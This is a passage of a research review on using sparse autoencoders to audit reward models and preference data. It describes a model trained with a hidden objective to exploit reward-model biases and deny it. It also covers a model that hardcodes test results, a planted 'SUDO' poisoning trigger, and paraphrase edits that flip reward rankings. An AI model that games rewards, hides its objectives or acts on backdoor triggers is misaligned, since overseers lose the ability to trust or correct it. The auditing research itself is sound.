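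Google DeepMind's team had a similar experience while building its detector of harmful requests. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful examples from harmless ones responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team doubted that linear probes alone would have revealed this, but thought it could plausibly have found such faults without SAEs given more time. It also mentions manual inspection as an alternative. Reading fifty examples from each set would probably have been enough to notice the problem.

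### How the win rate depended on the comparison

An earlier Anthropic study had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting text about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to work out why their own results were so different, and found that the number of wins for SAEs depended heavily on what the baseline could read:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe won |
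|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Strongest activation over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two, chosen by validation | Last token or a weighted average over all tokens, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

In the first comparison, both methods use only the activations at the last token. In the second, the SAE probe uses the whole text by taking each feature's highest strength at any token, while the baseline still uses only the last token. If the clue is a word in the middle of a long text, only the SAE probe can detect it directly. The jump to 19.6% therefore partly measures the benefit of using the whole text, which is unrelated to SAEs.

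The Anthropic study had let its baseline use the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each raw activation. This works well for SAE features, which are mostly zero until their concept appears. It works badly for raw activations, because each one mixes many concepts and its highest value may come from an irrelevant word. Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baseline a better way to read the whole text. With $\mathbf{x}_t$ as the activations at token $t$, the classifier learns one direction $\mathbf{q}$ for where to look and another, $\mathbf{v}$, for what to look for:

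$$s = \sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v}), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q}}}{\sum_u e^{\mathbf{x}_u \cdot \mathbf{q}}}$$

With this baseline available, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. That is still above 2.2%, so SAEs were the better choice on a few datasets, but more than half of the apparent wins had depended on a weak baseline. Kantamneni and Engels write that they wanted SAEs to win and repeatedly found promising results that disappeared when they put the same effort into the baseline.

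Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Good reasoning or a finished answer

In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) used rewards to choose the training data for an SAE. They took a public collection of solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, each with a reward between −1 and 3. They labelled 1,000 solutions with a reward of at least 2 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad reasoning. Then they ran Llama 3.1 8B on the solutions and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations. The SAE's loss did not include the reward.

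They measured how well the features separated the two groups with the silhouette score. For one solution, let $a$ be its average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The average silhouette score is near 1 if the groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 if they overlap completely. With all 16,384 features, it was 0.005. Nagilla and colleagues then kept only the features that each separated the groups on their own, and used a standard method called UMAP to reduce them to a two-dimensional map. The score on the map was 0.79.

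The 0.79 is inflated because the same 2,000 solutions served to choose the features and to score them. An invented case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose all 16,384 features are independent random noise, unrelated to the reward. In a sample of 1,000 solutions per group, the difference between the group averages will still exceed three standard errors for about 44 features, by luck alone. Each of these separates the groups by only about 0.15 standard deviations. But someone who adds them up, with each sign set to match the lucky difference, gets a score that separates the groups by

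$$\sqrt{44} \times 0.147 \approx 0.97$$

standard deviations, which is an AUC of about 0.75. On new solutions the same score would have an AUC of 0.5. Choosing the features on one half of the solutions and scoring them on the other half would have exposed the problem.

The high score depended on the SAE's training data as well as on selection. Nagilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with an SAE that other researchers had trained on ordinary text from the same language model. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and mapping the 50 most different ones gave a silhouette of only 0.02. The clusters appeared only when the SAE had been trained on the solutions being analyzed. They conclude that their SAE had fitted this sample. Its features may also have suited mathematical reasoning better than those of the general SAE. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to train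 an SAE on similar solutions without filtering by reward, which they leave to future work.

They also asked how much of the difference between the groups was visible in the text. They trained classifiers on the words and phrases in each solution, and on simple facts about its form:

| What the classifier could use | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| The same, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
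| Length, whether the reasoning section was closed, whether there was a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

These figures come from cross-validation, in which a classifier is repeatedly trained on part of the data and scored on the rest. In a separate run, the word classifier had an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on solutions it had never seen, so plain text was enough to separate the groups fairly well. But AUC and silhouette score are on different scales, so these results don't show that the word classifier matched or beat the SAE's silhouette score of 0.79.

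A boxed answer is the usual way to mark the final result of a maths problem. It appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones. For a yes-or-no cue, the AUC follows directly from those two rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.99 - 0.69) = 0.65$$

The box alone therefore accounts for much of the three cues' combined effect. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the split between "good" and "bad" reasoning mostly reflected whether the solution was complete.

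That conclusion seems a little too strong given the paper's own table. Removing digits and answer formatting hardly affected the word classifier, so it must have used other differences as well, perhaps in topic, difficulty or the reasoning itself. The AUC for the three cues also varied by about 0.20 in either direction. A safer conclusion is that completeness was one large difference between the groups, and that the SAE analysis doesn't show that its features tracked anything deeper.

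Completeness isn't necessarily a spurious feature either, since an unfinished solution, as with the kettle instructions, usually deserves a lower reward. But it would be a mistake to read the clusters as evidence about the quality of the reasoning. Two of the selected features had readable themes, one for mathematical symbols and one for words such as "formula" and "remember", but Nagilla and colleagues didn't ablate these features or edit any solutions, and they make no causal claim.

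### A language model that exploits invented biases

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and other Anthropic researchers published a test in which SAEs looked much more useful. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. They called this an auditing game. Three teams succeeded.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. Anthropic made up 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and had the language model read synthetic documents that presented them as findings about reward models. Further training taught the model to exploit most of these biases and to deny doing so. The researchers left a few biases out of this further training to test whether the model would exploit them anyway because it had read about them.

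The teams' success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. A team knows the answer after playing once, so nobody could rerun the same team without its SAE. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced the teams with AI agents, which could attempt the game repeatedly. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. Semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording.

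In one published example, an interpretability tool led an agent to suspect that a language model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this by questioning the model.

But the training data in this game included documents that explicitly described the biases. Marks later wrote that semantic search was a good baseline, which made the task less impressive as evidence for SAEs than he had thought. His main lesson was that it is easier than he had realised to understand training data without interpretability tools. A real reward model is trained on preference pairs, which don't include documents explaining the biases it will learn.

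### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the game with Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download. They trained it on the original synthetic documents and then on pairs of its own responses. A classifier scored each response by the number of applicable biases it exploited, and training favoured the higher-scoring responses. The model also exploited five biases left out of the pairs, so it had learned something more general than the specific biases in them.

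The replicated model was harder to catch by prompting than the original. At Anthropic, having the original model write the user's next message revealed information about its biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person sentence about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both rates were close to zero after concealment training.

Sheshadri and colleagues then used an SAE that another company, Goodfire, had trained on the original Llama model. They added up each feature's activation on the token that introduces the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their training pairs, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, such as where it gave a country's population in brackets, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or told the user to vote. It was also active on the synthetic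 documents about the biases. The SAE had not been trained on this model or those documents, which makes the finding more promising for practical use.

The authors say they don't know whether the feature would have helped an audit team, since they didn't run a game and already knew the biases when they looked at it. In the original Llama model, the feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical content, so its usual label would have been of little use to a team. But a team that read the passages where it was active would have seen population figures, film recommendations and appeals to vote side by side, and might well have asked what they had in common. Someone reading ordinary responses could notice the same oddities, but would have to pick them out from everything else in the text.

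### Do planted behaviours favour SAEs?

Later work suggests that the original game was unusually favourable to SAEs. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI agent different tools for finding those behaviours. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

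SAEs did help in one case, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features drew its attention to AI policy. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 attempts. Another model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. There, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent saw them and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

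*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested SAEs on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the language model Gemma 3 misreported the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. They collected many such edits, including ones that made little difference, and asked AI agents to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also look up the strongest SAE features at chosen tokens, or use one of two other tools that describe activations in words. None of the tools improved the predictions.

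Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier for these tools because training on a narrow behaviour leaves traces that seem out of place. A feature for film recommendations stands out if it is active while the user is asking about photosynthesis. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter's name. A list of active features will include that cause along with many other things, but it won't show which of them produced the mistake.

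### What carries over to reward models

None of these experiments looked for biases in a reward model. Kantamneni and colleagues' work on dataset faults comes closest, because a reward model is also a classifier that can pick up accidental patterns in labelled data. Its linear last layer also resembles their logistic regression baseline. Running that baseline over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring examples is nearly the same as reading examples scored by a reward model. Their results are therefore fairly good evidence that a reader can find the strongest spurious feature without an SAE. They are weaker evidence that a reader can find a second or third feature hidden by a stronger one, and a reward model is likely to have several spurious features.

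The study by Nagilla and colleagues is more useful for its control than for its result about SAEs. It used rewards given to solutions written during reinforcement learning and applied the SAE to the activations of an ordinary language model, so it couldn't show what any reward model responds to. But anyone who ranks a reward model's SAE features by how well they separate high scores from low ones runs the same two risks, that the separation isn't real and that an SAE wasn't needed to find it. Testing the features on fresh responses would check for the first, and training a simple text classifier would check for the second.

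The teams in the auditing game searched a language model that acted on reward model biases, not a reward model itself. The language model produced evidence of these biases by putting film recommendations into answers where they didn't belong. A reward model doesn't write responses, so its bias toward film recommendations shows only when someone gives it a response that contains one, and its SAE features for them don't activate until then. Once the sample includes such responses, an SAE could still help by grouping the odd passages, as the replication's feature did, but it can't make up for a sample in which the attribute never occurs.

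## Sparse autoencoders in current reward models

The reward model in the GPT-J study was already dated in 2024. Researchers have since applied SAEs to stronger reward models to express the reward as a readable sum of features, to identify the training pairs that matter for safety, and to detect rankings that reverse when the wording changes. None of these studies was designed to list spurious features, but anyone who wants to use SAEs for this needs to know how well the features in these studies match their labels.

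### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "offers further help". Four kinds of evidence could support the claim that a reward model rewards such offers:

- Plausible label: the texts that activate the feature mostly contain offers of help.
- Correlation with preference: the feature is more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones.
- Effect inside the model: the reward changes when researchers ablate or strengthen the feature.
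- Effect of edited text: the reward changes when someone adds an offer of help to a response and scores it again.

A feature labeled as detecting offers of help could correlate with preference and change the reward when ablated, even if it actually responds to any friendly last sentence. Testing the claim about offers of help directly requires editing the text.

### A reward made of SAE features

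Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, put the SAE inside the reward model. They call the result SARM and build it in four steps:

1. Run 50 million short passages of web text through a Llama 3 language model and record the activations halfway up the network, at the last token of each sentence. This token is usually punctuation, and they expect its activations to reflect the whole sentence.
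2. Train a TopK SAE on these activations, with 16 features for every entry in the activation vector.
3. Discard the upper half of the network and the SAE's decoder, and attach a linear reward layer to the features.
4. Train the lower half of the network and the reward layer on 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, keeping the SAE's encoder fixed.

With $z_i$ as the strength of feature $i$ at the last token of the response, the reward is

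$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i.$$

Smith could not account for all of a reward difference by ablating features. SARM avoids this problem because the features are the reward layer's only input.

The fourth step could make the features harder to interpret, though. The encoder stays fixed while the layers that feed it keep changing, so training can alter which texts activate a feature, and nothing in the preference loss keeps a feature tied to a single concept. Zhang and colleagues rightly label the features after this training, but they don't measure whether the features became harder to interpret.

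To label the features, they ran SARM on another preference dataset, RM-Bench, and collected passages that activated each feature. GPT-4o then described what the passages had in common and scored their consistency from 1 to 5. The paper lists ten features, and their weights have the expected signs. Features for calculations and ethics raise the reward, and features for insults and criminal advice lower it.

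Some of the printed passages fit their labels badly. The feature for "ethical considerations" is active on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The one for "guidance and support" is active on a similar offer, and the one for "general advice" on a passage that ends by wishing the user happy reading. All three have positive weights. They may partly be features for friendly closing lines, since SARM computes its reward from the last token of the response, where a closing line would be. That is a good hypothesis about a spurious feature. Adding and deleting such lines would test it, but Zhang and colleagues didn't edit any responses.

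For their causal test, they took the feature most associated with safe responses in RM-Bench, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in RewardBench 2. Rewards rose for the preferred responses to safety prompts and barely changed for all other responses.

This looks like strong evidence of an effect inside the model, but the formula guarantees most of it. Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ changes the reward by

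$$\Delta r = (c-1)\,w_i z_i,$$

so the reward must change wherever the feature is active and can't change anywhere else. All the test can reveal is where the feature is active. It confirms on new data that the feature goes with safe responses, which is a correlation.

### Did the SAE make the reward model better?

SARM's largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3 and Skywork's older Llama model, which has nearly twice as many parameters, at 71.8. Skywork's next Llama model overtook it, averaging 83.0 over the same six categories in the scores that Liu and colleagues report.

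Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's score to 68.4, so the SAE's training helped. Training the SAE on every token instead of sentence ends gave 71.5. SARM was not compared with the same half-network trained on the same pairs with an ordinary reward layer on its raw activations. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the SAE improved the reward model or only harmed it less than a random layer did.

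Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a simpler design in *SparseRM*. They left the language model Gemma 2 9B unchanged, picked the 256 SAE features whose activation rates differed most between good and bad responses, and trained a small network to compute a reward from them. The table shows how often the better response got the higher reward.

| Input to the small network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
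|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the chosen SAE features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto the chosen features' directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Raw activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Raw activations did at least as well as anything from the SAE. Feature strengths, which SARM uses, did about as well as random directions. SARM also trains the layers below its SAE, so it may lose less information than the SAE tested here.

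The best SAE version did come out 0.3 to 1.2 points ahead when the rewards were used to filter training data for a language model. *SparseRM* attributes this to SAE directions being more stable when the text differs from the training data. That is possible, but gains this small need to be confirmed with repeated training runs before anyone relies on them.

### Finding the pairs that teach safety

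For SAFER, Li and colleagues used SAE features to decide which preference pairs to change before training a new reward model. They first trained Llama reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, mostly concerned with safety, and fitted SAEs with 16,384 features to their activations. They then compared each feature's total activation over the preferred responses, $h_i^+$, with its total over the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

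$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

$C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it stops rare features from dominating the ranking. If $C$ is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40. A feature with totals of 3 and 1 has the same ratio but scores 0.02.

GPT-4o rated how relevant the top-ranked features were to safety, and Li and colleagues kept 32 that got the highest rating, 5 out of 5. People also rated 500 random features using the same example texts. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points. Both could still be wrong about a feature if its example texts are misleading.

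Two of the published features show why labels should be read alongside correlations. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harmful material, yet its score is +0.59, meaning it is more active in preferred responses. Perhaps it activates on refusals that name the harm. Another feature is described as avoiding violence and promoting respect, but it is on the list of unsafe features because it is more active in rejected responses. In one of its examples, the rejected response is a refusal to explain how to stab an enemy in the video game *Dark Souls*, so the feature may track needless refusals.

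To score a training pair, Li and colleagues added up the strengths of the safe features in a response, subtracted those of the unsafe ones and divided by the response's length. The pair's score is the result for the preferred response minus the result for the rejected one. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models and tested them on RewardBench. With 5% of the labels flipped, the results were:

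| How they chose the pairs | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels flipped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 | not tested | not tested |
| By SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

The SAE features lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score. Flipping only 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, cut the smaller model's safety score to 83.1. Other layers, dictionary sizes and numbers of features gave similar results, and some lowered safety further, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of settings.

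Removing bad pairs had a less clear benefit. Dropping the lowest-scoring 4% raised safety to 94.2 for the smaller model and 96.5 for the larger one, gains of less than two points. The paper's tables give two different scores, 95.95 and 94.83, for the 3-billion-parameter model with 8% removed, so a gain of this size could be noise.

The label-flipping result is good evidence that the features sort pairs by safety, but much weaker evidence that the original reward model relied on those features. A new model trained on flipped labels learns from the text of the pairs, so any method that picked out refusals of harmful requests should have much the same effect. A linear probe could probably pick them out, and perhaps a search for responses that begin with "I cannot" could too, but Li and colleagues tried neither. The closest they came to having a reader inspect the pairs was using GPT-4o-mini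 to score them, and the inspection baseline involves much more than scoring.

In a small test inside the model, multiplying one refusal feature by five raised the reward of the preferred response by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs. In 20 ordinary chat pairs, the average change was 0.02. Unlike in SARM, an effect on the reward was not guaranteed, because more layers follow this SAE. But the test covered only one feature and 40 pairs, with no random feature for comparison.

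In SAFER, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to remove features that separate preferred from rejected responses but have nothing to do with safety. For someone looking for spurious features, the removed ones are the most interesting part of the work because they are the candidates to examine. Reading through them would have taken very little effort.

### Rankings that flip

Liu and colleagues started from the text. They took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing what the responses said, in three ways:

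- Paraphrase: find the five tokens in each response to which the reward is most sensitive, have GPT-4o reword them, and repeat up to 15 times until the ranking flips.
- Added sentences: append a warning to the better response, saying for example that it may be harmful, and an endorsement to the worse one.
- Trigger: insert the word "SUDO" into the prompt. This applies only to a reward model that other researchers had deliberately trained on poisoned data, so it is a planted bias.

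On harmlessness pairs from the HH data, paraphrases flipped 41% of the correct rankings of Skywork's newer Llama model, and added sentences flipped 36%. For Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, the figures were 53% and 76%. The trigger flipped 92.5% of the poisoned model's rankings.

These are effects of edited text, which neither SARM nor SAFER provides. They are also harder to interpret than they seem. A response that warns readers it may be misleading has arguably become worse, so a reward model that scores it lower isn't obviously wrong. Appending only the endorsement would have been a better test. The paraphrasing continues until something flips, and it can change the tone. In one published example, a gentle remark about using alcohol to calm down becomes "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to". Liu and colleagues assume that people would still prefer the same response, but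 they don't report testing this with people.

### Detecting the flips

They next trained a small neural network to tell flipped pairs from untouched ones, using the absolute difference between the two responses' features, $|\mathbf{z}^w - \mathbf{z}^l|$, averaged over tokens. On paraphrases in the HH data, its accuracy across four reward models was 92% to 95% with SAE features and 51% to 56%, barely better than guessing, with raw activations. For the trigger, its accuracy was 92.7% with SAE features and 54.3% with raw activations.

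This result favours SAEs more heavily than any other in this area, and it conflicts with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes rarely beat good baselines. Part of the gap may come from taking absolute differences between the two responses' activations, which destroys information in raw activations that SAE features keep. Suppose the rejected response's raw activations are zero and an edit changes the preferred response's from (0.3, −0.3) to (−0.3, 0.3). The absolute differences are identical, so no classifier using them could detect the edit. An SAE with one feature for each of those directions would give (0.42, 0) before and (0, 0.42) after, which a classifier could easily tell apart.

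Liu and colleagues also tried a linear probe on the poisoned model's raw activations. It was right 49% of the time on paraphrases and 81% on added sentences, compared with 93% and 98% for SAE features. They don't say whether the probe was given the signs. A control with random features, passed through the same ReLU before averaging, would show how much of the advantage comes from the SAE's training.

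The classifier may also have relied on GPT-4o's style, because GPT-4o wrote every flipped paraphrase while the untouched responses came from the HH data. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, the SAE classifier's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 72.5%. With new warnings and endorsements, it fell from 93.9% to 83.1%. Raw activations still did worse, at 53.5% and 54.9%, so the SAE kept an advantage, though a smaller one.

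Of roughly 1,430 pairs that the Skywork model ranked correctly, GPT-4o's paraphrases reversed the ranking of 586 and left about 845 unchanged. Comparing these two existing groups would have been a better control, because a detector of unstable rankings should be able to separate them and a detector of GPT-4o's style could not.

### Restoring the rankings

Liu and colleagues tried two repairs. One suppresses the 200 SAE features whose activation rises most under a given kind of edit. The other learns a correction to the reward from all the SAE features. They compared both with controls on the poisoned model. The table gives the share of flipped HH rankings that each restored.

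| Repair | Paraphrase | Added sentences | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress 200 selected SAE features | 35.4% | 50.4% | 95.1% |
| Suppress 200 random SAE features | 34.8% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| Correction learned from SAE features | 26.6% | 92.0% | 21.3% |
| Correction learned from raw activations | 18.6% | 74.9% | 14.0% |

The trigger result is the best evidence in these papers of an effect inside the model, because the selected features restored nearly all the rankings and random features restored few.

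For paraphrases, selecting the features made no difference. Both versions replace the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and the reconstruction error alone may explain the restored rankings. The paraphrasing stops as soon as a ranking flips, so many pairs are misranked by only a small margin, and almost any change to the activations will correct some of them.

Suppression can also lower benchmark scores. For Skywork's Qwen model, suppressing the features selected for paraphrases in the HH data cut the RewardBench 2 score from 83.0 to 59.6. The learned correction left the score at 83.0 but restored only a third of those rankings.

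Liu and colleagues highlight the tokens that activate each feature instead of labeling the features. For added sentences and triggers, the highlights land on the inserted text. This confirms that the features respond to the edit, but the researchers wrote the edit, so the SAE only located a known problem inside the model. The paper leaves detecting unknown problems to future work.

### What each paper supplies

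| | SARM | SAFER | *Preference Instability* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible label | Yes, from GPT-4o | Yes, with a human check | No, only highlighted tokens |
| Correlation with preference | Yes | Yes | No, features are matched to edits instead |
| Effect inside the model | Guaranteed by the formula | One feature, 40 pairs | Yes, with random features as a control |
| Effect of edited text | No | No | Yes, but with edits chosen before the SAE was used |
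| Compared with raw activations | No | No | Yes |
| Compared with a linear probe | No | No | Yes, for detection |
| Compared with the inspection baseline | No | No | No |

None of these papers used an SAE feature to identify a candidate attribute and then confirmed it by editing fresh responses. Smith did this by hand in 2024, on a much weaker reward model.

### Does a feature respond to new text that fits its label?

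A feature can fit its label on every text that activates it and still fail to activate on similar texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this by showing GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a feature and asking for ten new ones like them. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate it. Their method doesn't use the feature's label, so a vague label can't cause a low score.

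Most of the 1,347 features of a Gemma 2 SAE that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 responded to half or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Blinded raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves, so poor passages didn't cause the failures.

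Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. These averages probably overstate the SAEs' sensitivity, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare features and features that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. That removed half of the features they sampled at the smaller size and 79% at the larger. The rare features would be especially relevant to a search for unknown biases.

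Low sensitivity makes a bias look smaller or less consistent than the feature's label implies. If an attribute affects the reward only through one feature, which adds $a$ points when active and is active on a share $q$ of the responses with the attribute, then adding the attribute raises the reward by $qa$ on average. With $a = 1$ and $q = 0.2$, four in five edits would leave the reward unchanged, and someone who tried three edits would have about an even chance of seeing no effect.

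Nobody has published these measurements for a reward model's SAE. They would matter most for SARM, which computes its reward only from the SAE's features. If SARM's feature for criminal advice misses a new way of describing a theft, and no other feature picks it up, the response isn't penalised for it. In an ordinary reward model, the same miss makes the SAE less reliable as a research tool, but the network may still penalise the advice because its reward doesn't depend on the SAE.

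## Describing the preference data instead of the model

A reward model learns from people's choices, so some of its spurious features should be visible in those choices before training. String counts in the HH data revealed that raters disliked URLs, but counting only helps someone who already has a string in mind. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) uses a small SAE to list how paired responses differ, then estimates which differences people preferred. This method doesn't need a reward model, so its results describe the data rather than what any particular model learned from it.

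### From pairs of responses to a list of preferences

The method has three steps:

1. An embedding model turns responses A and B into vectors of 1,536 numbers that represent their meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract B's vector from A's and train an SAE with 32 features on the differences. About four features are active for each pair, and they can be negative. If a feature stands for emojis, +0.8 might mean that A has more of them and −0.8 that B does.
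2. GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what sets the responses apart. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges from the description alone which response fits it better. The correlation between these judgements and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. Movva and colleagues keep only features with a statistically significant fidelity.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature $z_j$ relates to the human choice, with the difference in word count $\ell$ as a control:

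$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

Each reported effect is a difference in win rate, calculated as how often A wins when A has the attribute minus how often A wins when B has it. The order of the responses is random, so an effect of −31 points means the response with the attribute wins about 35% of the time instead of 50%.

The check on descriptions is lenient, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical description accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in its feature. The regression controls only for length, so the estimate for refusals, for example, includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany a refusal. Movva and colleagues treat the descriptions as a starting point and advise reading the pairs behind them.

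### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: LMArena (votes from the site once called Chatbot Arena), Community Alignment and PRISM (conversations about values), HH-RLHF, Reddit (comments compared by upvotes), PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) and the Tulu 3 mixture (compiled to train an open language model). They removed questions with objectively correct answers because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness.

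For five of the datasets, they compared how well three methods predict the human choice. The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the SAE features' improvement over guessing as a share of the reward model's improvement.

| Dataset | SAE features | Full embeddings | Fine-tuned reward model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
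| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is impressive for a list that takes a few minutes to read. But on HH-RLHF, a reward model can learn far more from the labels than the list describes. Most of that gap arises before the SAE is applied, since even the full embeddings achieve only about half of the reward model's improvement. The embeddings also leave out the prompt, and adding interactions between the prompt and response raised the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674.

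The HH-RLHF list overlaps with what Smith found inside the GPT-J reward model. One feature, with an effect of −14 points, describes responses that express uncertainty or deflect. Another, with an estimated effect of −5, describes responses that don't acknowledge the user's thanks. None of the 24 features with reliable descriptions mentions URLs, although a URL was one of the clearest patterns in the string counts. An SAE with 32 features has little room for rare attributes. On Community Alignment, an SAE with 128 features produced 72 distinct, well-described features instead of 24, but also many near-duplicates.

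### Votes against refusals and against sustainability

On LMArena, refusing the user's request had the largest effect, at −31 points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response declined a sexual or otherwise harmful request, and people almost always chose the other, which complied. HH-RLHF shows the opposite preference, with an effect of −14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains on contradictory labels.

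Whether the LMArena votes contain a spurious feature depends on the standard used. The users wanted the content and voted for it, so a reward model that penalises refusals has learned their preferences correctly. A developer who wants harmful requests refused would still consider that penalty a mistake. The regression doesn't show which standard to use.

Community Alignment has a better candidate for a spurious feature. Emphasising environmental sustainability had an effect of −34 points, although 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In the examples, sustainability was irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or thrift shopping for environmental reasons. The dataset's creators had asked a language model for responses with diverse values, which probably explains why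 sustainability came up so often where it was irrelevant. The raters may have disliked the digressions rather than sustainability itself, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### Relabelling a thousand pairs

Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal pattern affects a trained reward model. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model on LMArena, then trained it again after flipping the labels of the pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature. With 1,000 labels flipped, accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy on the other questions did not change significantly.

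This is causal evidence about the data, because only the labels changed. As with the label flipping in SAFER, it's weaker evidence that the SAE was needed, since Movva and colleagues had used an LLM judge to find explicit refusals for another check. They also don't report whether the new reward model favours needless refusals. This matters because a later study of RewardBench 2 suggests that a model can score better on its safety questions by favouring apologies.

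### Principles written by a language model

*What's in My Human Feedback?* includes two comparisons that keep the embeddings but replace the SAE. One uses the 32 embedding dimensions that vary most, and the other uses the top 32 principal components, the directions in which the differences vary most. On average, 19.6 of the 32 SAE features had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 12.7 of the dimensions and 4.9 of the components. So the SAE makes embeddings easier to describe. A developer choosing a method also needs to know how it compares with having a language model read the pairs.

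Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do exactly that. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to a list of written principles, called a constitution. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and look for the principles. If $p_o$ are the original choices and $p_M(c)$ are the choices that language model $M$ makes when given constitution $c$, they want at most $n$ principles that solve

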